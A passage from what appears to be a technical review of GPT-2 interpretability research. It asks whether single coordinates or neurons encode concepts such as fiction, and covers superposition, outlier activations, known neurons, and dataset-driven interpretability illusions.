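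The standard explanation of how a model could do this is superposition, which means storing concepts as overlapping directions. This is possible because random directions in 768 dimensions barely overlap. The dot product of two such directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. If 50 concepts of equal strength are present on a token, the other 49 add random interference of about √49 × 0.036 = 0.25 to a reading of any one of them, which is tolerable when the concept itself contributes 1. If all 32,768 were present, the interference would be about 6.5 and the reading would be useless. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at a time.

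Under superposition, each coordinate holds small contributions from thousands of concepts. Its top-activating examples may come from several of these concepts, or from whichever one produces the largest values. A very common or useful concept could still have a coordinate mostly to itself, but there aren't enough coordinates for every concept to have one.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

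The most prominent coordinates in GPT-2 stand out because of their size. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, define an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average. GPT-2's largest variance was about 3,512, while BERT's was about 5. Rudman et al. attribute the outliers to the uneven frequency of tokens in the training data. This differs from the explanation based on the Adam optimizer, but both could be partly right if token frequency creates a large signal and Adam puts it on a single coordinate.

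Massive activations are a more extreme case, in which a few coordinates take enormous values on particular tokens, often the first. In GPT-2 medium, Kaul and colleagues found outliers in the same coordinates at every position, with the most extreme on the first token. Many attention heads also attend mostly to that token, apparently when they have nothing useful to attend to. Researchers have linked the extreme activations to this attention pattern, but when Kaul and colleagues stopped the pattern, the outliers at other positions remained.

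These values can dominate a search. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that when GPT-2 processed Wikipedia text, 97.0% of the variance at its middle layer lay along a single direction, the first principal component. The other 767 perpendicular directions share the remaining 3%, averaging about 0.004% each. Distances between raw activation vectors and rankings by raw difference in means will therefore mostly reflect the dominant direction. The same problem makes some sparse autoencoder features unreliable.

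It can also make a coordinate look like a fiction neuron when it isn't one. Suppose a coordinate is 3,000 on the first token and 0 on all others. Its average would be 3 over a 1,000-token story and 15 over a 200-token news report. The coordinate would separate such stories from such reports perfectly, but only because their lengths differ.

Leaving out the first token may solve much of the problem, depending on the model. Delisle and Tan report that doing so cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Anyone searching GPT-2 should recompute the share without the first token and, if one direction still dominates, subtract that direction before ranking coordinates.

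The outlier coordinates can still carry information, so discarding them altogether would be a mistake. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on five yes-or-no language tasks. They then took the single coordinate with the highest variance and found the cut-off that best predicted the answer. The table compares the accuracy of this method with the full model's, averaged over four random seeds.

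| Task | Full model | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 78.9% | 74.1% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| Average | 81.9% | 79.7% |

In the film review test, one number out of 768 was nearly as accurate as the whole model. This doesn't mean that GPT-2 had a sentiment coordinate when OpenAI released it, because fine-tuning rewarded the model for producing the sentiment label. GPT-2's three largest outliers stayed the same whatever the task, and accuracy rose with a coordinate's variance, so it seems more likely that fine-tuning put each task's answer on a coordinate that was already large. Showing that the released model has a fiction coordinate would require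 running the same test without fine-tuning. The result also doesn't carry over to every model, since BERT lost about 16% of its accuracy on average when restricted to one coordinate.

### A "fiction" direction in layer 8

Feature 4626 of an OpenAI sparse autoencoder, listed on Neuronpedia, shows how thinly a concept can be spread across coordinates. The autoencoder reads GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8, counting layers from 0. GPT-4o mini labelled the feature as mentions of "fiction" and its genres. The feature raises the scores of "fiction" and "novelist" most and is active on about one token in 510. Its label suggests that it tracks the word or topic rather than the genre of the text.

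Two tables on the page relate the feature to individual "neurons". These must be residual coordinates, because the autoencoder reads the residual stream. Judging by the column headings, the alignment table gives the feature's largest weights on single coordinates and each weight's share of the sum of all absolute weights. The correlation table gives the Pearson correlations between the feature's activation and the values of individual coordinates, so these correlations depend on the texts as well as the weights.

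| Table | Top three coordinates | Value for each |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 556, 32, 274 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 288, 575, 401 | 0.10 |

Feature 4626 shows no sign of being aligned with an axis. Its largest weight is 0.10, on coordinate 556. A direction of length 1 spread evenly over 768 coordinates would have a weight of 0.036 on each, but a random direction is uneven, and its largest weight would typically be about 0.11 or 0.12. Each of the feature's top three weights makes up 0.5% of the total, which is also about what a random direction would give.

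The correlations are also weak, since a correlation of 0.10 means that the coordinate accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the feature. The two lists share no coordinates, which is possible because a coordinate's correlation with the feature also depends on how much the coordinate varies for other reasons.

The results are similar for a fiction feature from a different autoencoder, trained on the stream at the entrance to layer 8. Its largest weight and largest correlation on Neuronpedia are both 0.12. Coordinates 288 and 401 appear in the correlation tables of both features, so they may be slightly connected with talk of fiction, but far too weakly for either to be a fiction neuron.

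Suppose mentions of fiction shift the residual vector by D along the feature's direction, and unrelated variation has the same standard deviation, s, on every axis. The effect size is then D/s along the direction but only 0.10 × D/s on coordinate 556. The number of texts needed to detect a difference grows with one over the square of the effect size, so a search on the coordinate needs 1/0.10² = 100 times as many. If D/s is 1, a test with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about 16 texts per group for the direction and about 1,600 for the coordinate. Correcting for thousands of coordinates would raise the second number further.

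More texts would make the researcher more certain that the difference exists, but they wouldn't make the coordinate a better detector. In this example, a text that mentions fiction would score higher than one that doesn't about 76% of the time on the direction, but only 53% on the coordinate. The example assumes equal noise across coordinates, which is unrealistic for GPT-2. A low-noise coordinate could do better than this, and an outlier coordinate could do far worse. The comparison also leaves out the data needed to find the direction.

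### Comparing coordinates with other directions

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, used many concepts to test whether coordinates are special. He compared six sets of directions in GPT-2 on properties such as part of speech. For each property, he sampled 5,000 tokens that had it and 5,000 that didn't, matching the two groups by token and position where possible. He used half of the sample to find the best cut-off for each direction and the other half to measure accuracy, then reported the best direction in each set.

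One set was the residual coordinates. Another was the MLP neurons' input weights, the w in the neuron formula, without the constant or GELU. Three more were sets of perpendicular directions he computed from the MLP weights or the activations, so each is a rotated version of the coordinate axes. The table shows his results for the residual stream after layer 6. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property of the token | Best coordinate | Best direction in the three rotated sets | Best MLP input direction |
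|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verb | 71% | 72% | 92% |
| Plural noun | 73% | 69% | 90% |
| Adjective | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Adverb | 71% | 70% | 80% |
| Repeated token | 60% | 64% | 88% |
| Last token of a word | 77% | 69% | 83% |

The coordinates did about as well as the rotated axes on most properties, as the rotation argument predicts. The MLP input directions did much better. There are four times as many of them, but that probably explains little of the gap, because quadrupling the number of random directions would bring the best one only about a tenth closer to the concept. A bigger problem is that Kearney says the model is GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, but his tables stop at layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small.

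Some exceptions also favoured the coordinates. For the last token of a word, the best coordinate after layer 9 reached 81%, against 71% for the best rotated direction. For plural nouns, one coordinate of the input vectors reached 84%, against 70%. So GPT-2 seems to place some information partly along its axes, at least for simple properties of a token. Kearney didn't test genre, which depends on a whole passage.

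## Which concepts have been found in single GPT-2 neurons?

Researchers have matched single GPT-2 neurons to words, letters, grammatical forms, places, programming code and British as opposed to American spelling. Nearly all of these are MLP neurons. The best evidence for residual coordinates is still Kearney's, which covers only simple properties of a token. A few MLP neurons have labels that suggest a literary genre, but none of the studies below tested individual GPT-2 units on texts sorted by genre.

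### The "an" neuron

The best-documented case is in GPT-2 large. At a 48-hour hackathon, a team investigated how the model predicts whether "a" or "an" comes next, since the right choice depends on a word it hasn't produced yet.

They first needed a prompt for which "an" was the top prediction, and this was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on GPT-2 small and found a prompt about picking an apple, for which GPT-2 large gave "an" a probability of 64%. They then applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the later layers. Over the first 30 layers, the scores moved towards "a", the more common word. After the MLP of layer 31 (counting from 0), they moved sharply towards "an".

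To find the cause, the team wrote a second prompt with "lemon" in place of "apple", so that the model predicted "a". They ran the lemon prompt again, but replaced one component's activation with its value from the apple prompt. This is called activation patching. They measured the effect as

recovery = (patched − lemon) / (apple − lemon)

where each term is the score of "an" minus the score of "a" in that run. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the apple result. Patching the whole MLP of layer 31 recovered 49%. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so the other 5,119 neurons contributed nothing on balance.

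That result comes from a single pair of prompts, so the team also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. "An" was the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations. The trend was noisy, probably because other neurons also promote "an".

In the same text, "an" occurred about 12,000 times, but the model made it the top prediction about 1,500 times. The team concluded that GPT-2 large systematically under-predicts "an". The counts alone don't prove this, because a model that correctly gave "an" a 30% chance would not rank it first if it gave "a" 40%.

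The neuron's output weights have a much larger dot product with the vector for "an" than with the vectors for most other tokens, and a larger one than any other neuron's output weights have. Since GPT-2 scores each token by its dot product with the final residual stream, the neuron raises the score of "an" almost directly. This doesn't explain how the model determines that "apple" starts with a vowel. The neuron's input weights also resemble the vector for "an", so the neuron may partly amplify a signal from earlier layers.

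Other tokens matched single neurons less cleanly. For example, neuron 1921 in layer 28 seemed to predict "though", but it also predicted "however". The team then searched for pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation tracked how often the model predicted the token.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron might match a concept in one model by accident. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that develop every time the model is trained. They used five replications each of GPT-2 small and medium, all started from different random weights, so their neuron indices don't apply to OpenAI's models.

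They ran 100 million tokens through the copies. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They repeated the comparison after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copies, to measure how much correlation would appear if single neurons weren't special. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

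In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. In GPT-2 small, the share was 4.16% (roughly 1,530 neurons), which the researchers found surprising. Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally very active, as we would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Before GELU, the other neurons' activations look more like a bell curve.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons with several hundred automated tests, each of which measured how much of a neuron's variation a label could explain. In the most common family, each neuron responds to one word or word fragment. These neurons are mainly in the first two layers and often have several near-duplicates. A subgroup, covering 18 of the 26 letters, responds to single letters and, more weakly, to tokens that start with them. Other neurons respond to the previous token (for example, whether it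 contained a comma) or to the token's position in the text. Neurons that track negation, plurals or verb forms occur at all depths.

The last family, which the researchers call semantic, matters most for a fiction search. It includes neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, one for medical texts, and many that are active on any non-English text. These neurons were the hardest to test automatically. The researchers labelled each text using a topic model and the part of the dataset it came from. They acknowledge that this method probably missed many interpretable neurons, so it may have missed a fiction neuron.

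The study also sorted neurons by their effect on the output. From about halfway through the network, more and more neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, as the "an" neuron does. In the final layers, neurons that lower the scores of such a set become common. One group lowers the scores of years, yet its neurons are most often active when the next token is a year. Someone who read only the top-activating texts would call these "year neurons" and miss that they make years less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they balance the neurons that promote years.

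### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons strongly affect the prediction without representing any topic. In their replication of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues noticed a last-layer neuron that had very large weights but barely changed any token's score relative to the others. They called it an entropy neuron because it affects entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are.

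*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, explains how entropy neurons work and identifies six of them in the last layer of GPT-2 small. These neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen directions in the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on token scores. This makes the residual vector longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the model is less confident but still ranks the tokens in the same order.

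To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the quality of the predictions changed, then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 medium and in four other model families, including Llama 2.

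Entropy neurons could easily mislead a search for fiction. If stories are harder to predict than news reports, a neuron that tracks the model's uncertainty might have a higher average activation on stories and rank near the top, even though it would respond the same way to any other unpredictable text.

### Contextual neurons in Pythia

A neuron for fiction as a genre would have to respond to context as well as to individual tokens. The sparse probing study of 2023, which preceded the work on universal neurons, looked for neurons of this kind in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues trained their k-neuron probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties they tested fell into ten categories:

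- the human language of a document
- the programming language of a source file
- which part of the training data a document came from
- parts of speech
- grammatical relations
- word forms such as tense
- surface features such as capital letters
- particular compound words
- features of scientific papers
- facts about people, such as occupation

The third is the closest to a genre, but it describes where a text came from and not what kind of writing it is.

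In the early layers, many properties were spread over combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. The middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some contextual properties, such as whether a text was Python code, and one neuron responded to French. Some properties had their own neuron only in larger models. As models grew, others split into finer properties, and many stayed the same or appeared and disappeared unpredictably.

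Gurnee and colleagues called the neurons "seemingly" dedicated because they didn't think their method could prove that a neuron has only one meaning. A proof would require ruling out every other property the neuron might respond to and deciding what counts as one property, which is often unclear.

### Reading first-layer neurons from their weights

A first-layer neuron receives little except token vectors, position vectors and what attention has copied from earlier tokens, so its weights can be used to work out what it responds to. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild the input weights of GPT-2 small's first-layer neurons by adding up token vectors. They started with the token vectors most similar to a neuron's weights and kept adding others while the match improved. They measured the match by cosine similarity,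 which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For more than 80% of the neurons, the sum reached a similarity of at least 0.5, although some of these sums also included vectors from attention heads.

The sum for neuron 1844 is mostly first names, such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Rebecca", and has a similarity of 0.69. Neuron 186 matches "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said", with a similarity of 0.63. Neuron 12 is harder to name, since its list includes "CNN", "NBC", "Cold", "lying" and "TRUMP".

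The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors were random, adding up the 40 that best matched an arbitrary direction would already give a similarity of about 0.6. Real token vectors aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but it means that a list's coherence is better evidence than its score. A list of first names, for example, is very unlikely to arise by chance.

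Knittel and colleagues, who call their findings preliminary, also ran a small causal test on neuron 1321 in layer 7, which seemed to promote the word "to". Setting its output to zero lowered the score of "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening", so the neuron seems to matter after only some phrases that lead to "to".

These sums mostly describe how a neuron responds to the current token. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, looked at the influence of the surrounding text. Six of the 12 attention heads in GPT-2 small's first layer spread their attention widely and pay little regard to which tokens they are reading. Together, they compute something close to a weighted average of the text so far. Their combined input to a neuron is therefore roughly

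p₁c(t₁) + p₂c(t₂) + p₃c(t₃) + …

where p₁ is how much attention the first position receives and c(t₁) is a fixed contribution from the token there. Each neuron has its own list of contributions, one for every token in the vocabulary. A simple spam filter works in much the same way, by adding up a weight for each word in an email.

For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "British", "favour", "colour" and "organisation". The most negative come from "favor", "color", "organization" and "Texas". The neuron seems to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Gibson obtained these lists from the model's weights and one ordinary calibration text, used to estimate how the heads scale their attention. Neuron 704 was not active on that text, so the pattern can't be an artefact of how the examples were chosen.

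The formula is a good approximation of what the neuron receives from those six heads. On 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, its median correlation with the heads' true contribution was 0.95. This test didn't measure how accurately neuron 704 would sort British from American articles, which would require labelled texts.

### From tokens to genres

The table sorts the GPT-2 finds by kind. All of them are MLP neurons.

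| Kind | What the neuron responds to or promotes | Model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "an" as the next word (layer 31, neuron 892) | GPT-2 large | patching on one pair of prompts, 10 million tokens of text, output weights |
| Grammar | negation, plurals, verb forms | GPT-2 medium, replication | Gurnee and colleagues: automatic labels, and similar neurons in all five copies |
| Language | non-English text | GPT-2 medium, replication | Gurnee and colleagues: labels for parts of the dataset, and similar neurons in all five copies |
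| Code | programming (layer 0, neuron 1498) | GPT-2 small | Gibson: token contributions, and a comparison of two texts |
| Dialect | Commonwealth English (layer 0, neuron 704) | GPT-2 small | Gibson: token contributions |
| Topic | astronomy (layer 0, neuron 508) | GPT-2 small | Gibson: token contributions, and a comparison of two texts |
| Genre | no tested case | – | – |

The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom. Only the "an" neuron has support from all three of a causal test, activations on a large body of text and an analysis of its weights. This is partly because tokens can be counted, which makes them much easier to check than a concept like fantasy, where someone has to decide which texts qualify.

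Apart from neurons for literary prose, a category broader than any one genre, the closest candidates are in Gibson's appendix. It lists well over 100 first-layer neurons with the 50 tokens that contribute most to each. A language model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the labels from the token lists alone. OpenAI's automatic explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL were also written by a language model. The last column below is an interpretation of the token lists, not a test result.

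| Neuron | Label | Some of the top tokens | What it may track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 985 | Fantasy Literature | "cultivation", "Sect", "Immortal", "disciple", "Chapter" | online novels in one particular fantasy tradition |
| 966 | Narrative Descriptions | "looked", "slowly", "walked", "silence", "smiled" | scenes and physical description |
| 2229 | Narrative Storytelling | "story", "characters", "episode", "gameplay", "protagonist" | writing about stories and games |
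| 1093 | Literature and Media | "books", "novel", "readers", "fiction", "publishers" | writing about books |
| 973 | European History | "century", "king", "Roman", "Museum", "coins" | history as a topic |

Neuron 985's label, "fantasy", comes closest to naming a genre, but it is too broad. The neuron's top tokens suggest cultivation novels, a mostly Chinese genre in which characters train to gain magical powers or immortality. Nothing in the list suggests that the neuron would respond to other fantasy, such as *The Hobbit*. The list also contains "Previous" and a long token that looks like the text of several website buttons run together, so the neuron may partly detect pages that host cultivation novels.

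Neuron 966 is probably a better candidate for detecting fiction than neurons 2229 and 1093, because its tokens are ones that storytellers use, while theirs are ones that reviewers use. But memoirs and magazine features also describe people who walk slowly and smile. The first layer mostly adds up contributions from single tokens, so it contains little other information that could distinguish these texts from short stories.

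None of the labels mentions romance. The closest is neuron 2561, "Social Relationships", whose tokens include "married" and "dating" but also "therapy", "custody" and "diagnosis", which suggests articles about psychology or family life. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 has no romance neuron, because the list covers only one layer and DeepSeek R1 was told to leave out any neuron that seemed inappropriate, which could have removed one for erotic fiction.

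## How does the choice of dataset decide which concept appears?

A unit's top-activating examples can only come from the texts the researcher ran through the model. If those texts are all novels, the top 20 examples will be passages from novels whatever the unit responds to, and a reader will probably find something they have in common. The best evidence that this misleads researchers is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which found that one unit in BERT could seem to stand for a clear concept in one collection of texts and for an unrelated concept in another.

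### One unit, three meanings

The "neurons" in that study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, so they correspond to GPT-2's residual coordinates, not its MLP neurons. BERT puts a special token at the start of each input, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used that token's final vector to represent the whole sentence. For each coordinate, they sorted the sentences by value and read the top ten.

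Unit 221 shows the problem most clearly. Among Quora questions, its top sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940 and talks about a new stadium for Everton in June 2006. In novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each description fits its own examples well, so a researcher who had used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the description.

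The study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. The last column gives some of the patterns that readers found for other units and directions.

| Collection | Sentences | Unit 221 | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | meanings of songs | mathematics, programming, relationship advice |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | dated events | war history, population statistics, etymology |
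| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | not reported | Olympic athletes, school districts, television shows |
| Novels from BookCorpus | 198,085 | characters' small actions | flirtation, fantasy travel, quoted speech |

The last column contains possible matches for history, romance and fantasy, but war history came from Wikipedia text, while flirtation and fantasy travel came from novels. The published list doesn't link these patterns to particular units, so we can't tell whether one unit produced both war history and flirtation. Unit 221 shows that one unit can produce different patterns on different datasets.

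### Random directions do just as well

To find out how common such patterns are, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed readers sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on a single coordinate, some contained those with the highest scores on a random direction, and some contained random sentences. The readers knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Two people read each set.

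| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Readers rarely agreed on a pattern in random sets of sentences, so the patterns in the top sentences are not just imagined. The patterns in the top sentences were also stronger when they appeared, with about 6.8 of the ten sentences fitting the pattern for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in random sets that had a pattern.

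But the coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports that the residual stream's coordinate axes were no easier to interpret than random directions. A shared theme in a coordinate's top ten sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the coordinate is special, because most directions would have produced a theme too.

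Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average may be based on fewer than 25 units, because the 25 sets in the results table are the total for all four collections.

Novels gave the weakest results. Both readers found a pattern in all 14 coordinate sets from the two Wikipedia collections, but in only three of the six from novels. For random directions, they both found one in 15 of 17 sets from Wikipedia and two of six from novels. The samples are small, but single sentences from novels seem harder to sort into themes, which is a problem for anyone using this method to look for fiction.

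### Why the meaning changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing patterns partly to differences between the collections. Sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and novels occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. The highest values on a coordinate therefore belong to quite different sentences in each collection. Similarly, the most northerly towns in Italy are in the Alps and those in Australia are in the tropics, although north is the same direction in both countries.

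This explains why the pattern changes, but not why one appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction will often be neighbours. They tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. Their overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004).

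The test supports the idea that these local clusters contribute to the patterns. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from the clusters, which seems too strong because both scores are close to zero and the difference was not statistically significant in either Wikipedia collection alone.

A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many different units. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. But these outliers can't be the whole explanation, since the illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and then 10%, of the sentences.

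Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators themselves. The six annotators found patterns at very different rates, from 0.56 per set for one person to 1.6 for another.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting results to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that a unit responds to several unrelated things. If so, unit 221 might respond to both song titles and dated events, and each dataset would show whichever it contained. If local clusters are the explanation, unit 221 may not represent either. In both cases, a label based on one dataset would be wrong.

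### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A global concept becomes more common as we move along a direction, wherever we start.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction only works within one collection.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

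A coordinate would have to be global to count as a coordinate for fiction, because a dataset-level one could pass a test on held-out texts from the same collection but fail on texts from any other.

The researchers searched for global concepts using single tokens as stand-ins. They took the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every collection. For each coordinate, they sorted a collection's sentences by their value on that coordinate, split them into five equal groups and counted how often each token appeared in each group. They recorded a link between the token and the coordinate if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five counts can come in 120 orders, one steadily rising and one steadily falling, so chance alone would produce a link 1.7% of the time.

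| Collections in which the link held | Share of coordinate–token pairs |
|---|---|
| One particular collection | 23% to 30% |
| Two particular collections | 7% to 11% |
| Three particular collections | 3% to 4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

The 1.7% chance rate applies to a single collection, so the figure for all four should not be compared with it. If the collections were independent, a chance link in all four would occur about once in 13 million pairs. Global directions therefore exist in BERT, at least for tokens, but they are uncommon, since only about 7% of the links in any one collection held in all four.

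About a fifth of the links that held in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages apparently reversed direction between them, so that a higher value on the coordinate went with more of the token in one collection and less in the other.

The quotation mark had global links with 125 of BERT's 768 coordinates, and "she" had them with 70. Both tokens are common in novels, so in a search for fiction, many coordinates might separate novels from encyclopedia articles even if none of them represents fiction.

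Reading the top examples is a poor way to find even a global concept. Every sentence involves several concepts, and a direction may partly align with many of them. In the extreme case, each of the top ten sentences could illustrate a different concept, and the reader would see no pattern.

### Does this happen in GPT-2?

These results may not apply to GPT-2 unchanged. BERT reads a sentence in both directions, while GPT-2 only uses earlier tokens. The study looked at single sentences, which are often too short to show a genre, and at one vector in BERT's last layer. The researchers also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too. The study had only six annotators, and knowing the collection could have influenced what they saw.

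Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on GPT-2's residual coordinates. The closest check is on MLP neurons. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons, mainly in GPT-2 large, that promote one particular next token, as the "an" neuron does. They ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile, which includes code, books and academic papers, and kept the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most.

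Neo and colleagues then counted how many of The Pile's component datasets these top prompts came from. In all 50 cases they counted, the prompts came from at least two datasets, and most often from four. They take this as a sign that their neurons behave consistently, but acknowledge that the illusion could still occur. Their neurons are also an easy case, because a neuron that promotes "go" can do so in both a news report and a novel. We can't infer much from this result about neurons that seem to respond to a genre.

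Other work suggests that GPT-2's MLP neurons often respond to more than one thing even within a single dataset. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) ran 10,000 examples from OpenWebText through GPT-2 small. For each neuron, it took up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the highest activation, then grouped similar ones into features. The grouping helps a reader notice several meanings, but it can't reveal a meaning that appears only in texts outside OpenWebText.

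OpenAI similarly warned that its automatic explanations of GPT-2 XL's MLP neurons describe correlations and could fail badly on texts unlike those used to write them. This includes the more than 1,000 explanations that scored at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later audited OpenAI's explanations and found that even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates.

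A high score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific parts, describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that had an automatic interpretability score of 0.93 but responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

One current remedy is to combine collections, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does when it gathers strongly activating examples from both chat logs and web text before explaining a neuron. But merging two collections and taking the top ten can yield examples from only one of them. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the ranges of the top ten values overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two collections. In the other 62%, a merged top ten would come entirely from the collection with the higher values. Ranking each collection separately and comparing the lists is safer.

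### Activations reveal where a text came from

A model can also separate collections that differ less than Quora and novels do. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020) took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. It averaged each sentence's final-layer vectors and used a clustering program to group the sentences without the source labels.

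They labelled each cluster with its most common source and counted how many sentences came from that source. With five clusters, 88% of sentences matched for BERT-base. For GPT-2, 70% matched with five clusters and 85% with ten, after they reduced the vectors to their main principal components. Without that step, GPT-2's figure fell to about 40%. So a text's source seems to account for some of the larger differences between GPT-2's vectors, although none of these sources was a collection of novels.

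Of the sentences from other sources that BERT's clusters wrongly placed among the subtitles, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of sentences in the whole collection. Aharoni and Goldberg point out that pronouns and questions are typical of conversation. They are also typical of dialogue in novels, so a unit that tracks them could easily look like a fiction unit.

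A more recent example shows how a confound can produce a perfect result. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-14B 750 problems, 250 each requiring deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). Each kind of problem came from its own benchmark. A probe on layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. An identical probe for the benchmark also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels differed only in name.

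The researchers then used regression to remove the effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, when guessing would give 33.3%. This test can't establish their conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format, because removing the effect of the benchmark removes almost every average difference between the three groups. A linear probe would then score near chance even if Qwen represented the kinds of reasoning differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that this step may remove real signal.

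The same would happen in a search for the concept of fiction if all the fiction came from novels and all the non-fiction came from Wikipedia, so the researcher has to choose different texts.

### What separates novels from Wikipedia

Novels and Wikipedia articles differ in many ways besides one being fiction:

| | Novels | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | frequent | rare |
| Tense | usually past | past for events, present for descriptions and plot summaries |
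| Pronouns | many, including "I" and "you" | fewer, almost all third person |
| Names | a few characters, often by first name | many people and places, usually by full name or surname |
| Formatting | chapter headings, quotation marks | section headings, lists, dates in brackets |

Any of these differences could produce a high-scoring coordinate, and the way someone prepared the files can add more. BookCorpus, the usual source of novels in this field, consists of free, self-published books from the website Smashwords. It had almost no documentation until Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the files in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*.

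One sentence in BookCorpus that asks readers to return to Smashwords and buy their own copy appears 788 times. The sampled text also splits contractions into two words, as in "do n't". GPT-2 would process that differently from "don't", so a coordinate could separate BookCorpus from Wikipedia by detecting the spacing.

BookCorpus also contains many duplicates. Only 7,185 of its 11,038 books are unique. If a researcher splits the files randomly into two halves, a book with two copies has about a 50% chance of appearing in both halves, which undermines the held-out test.

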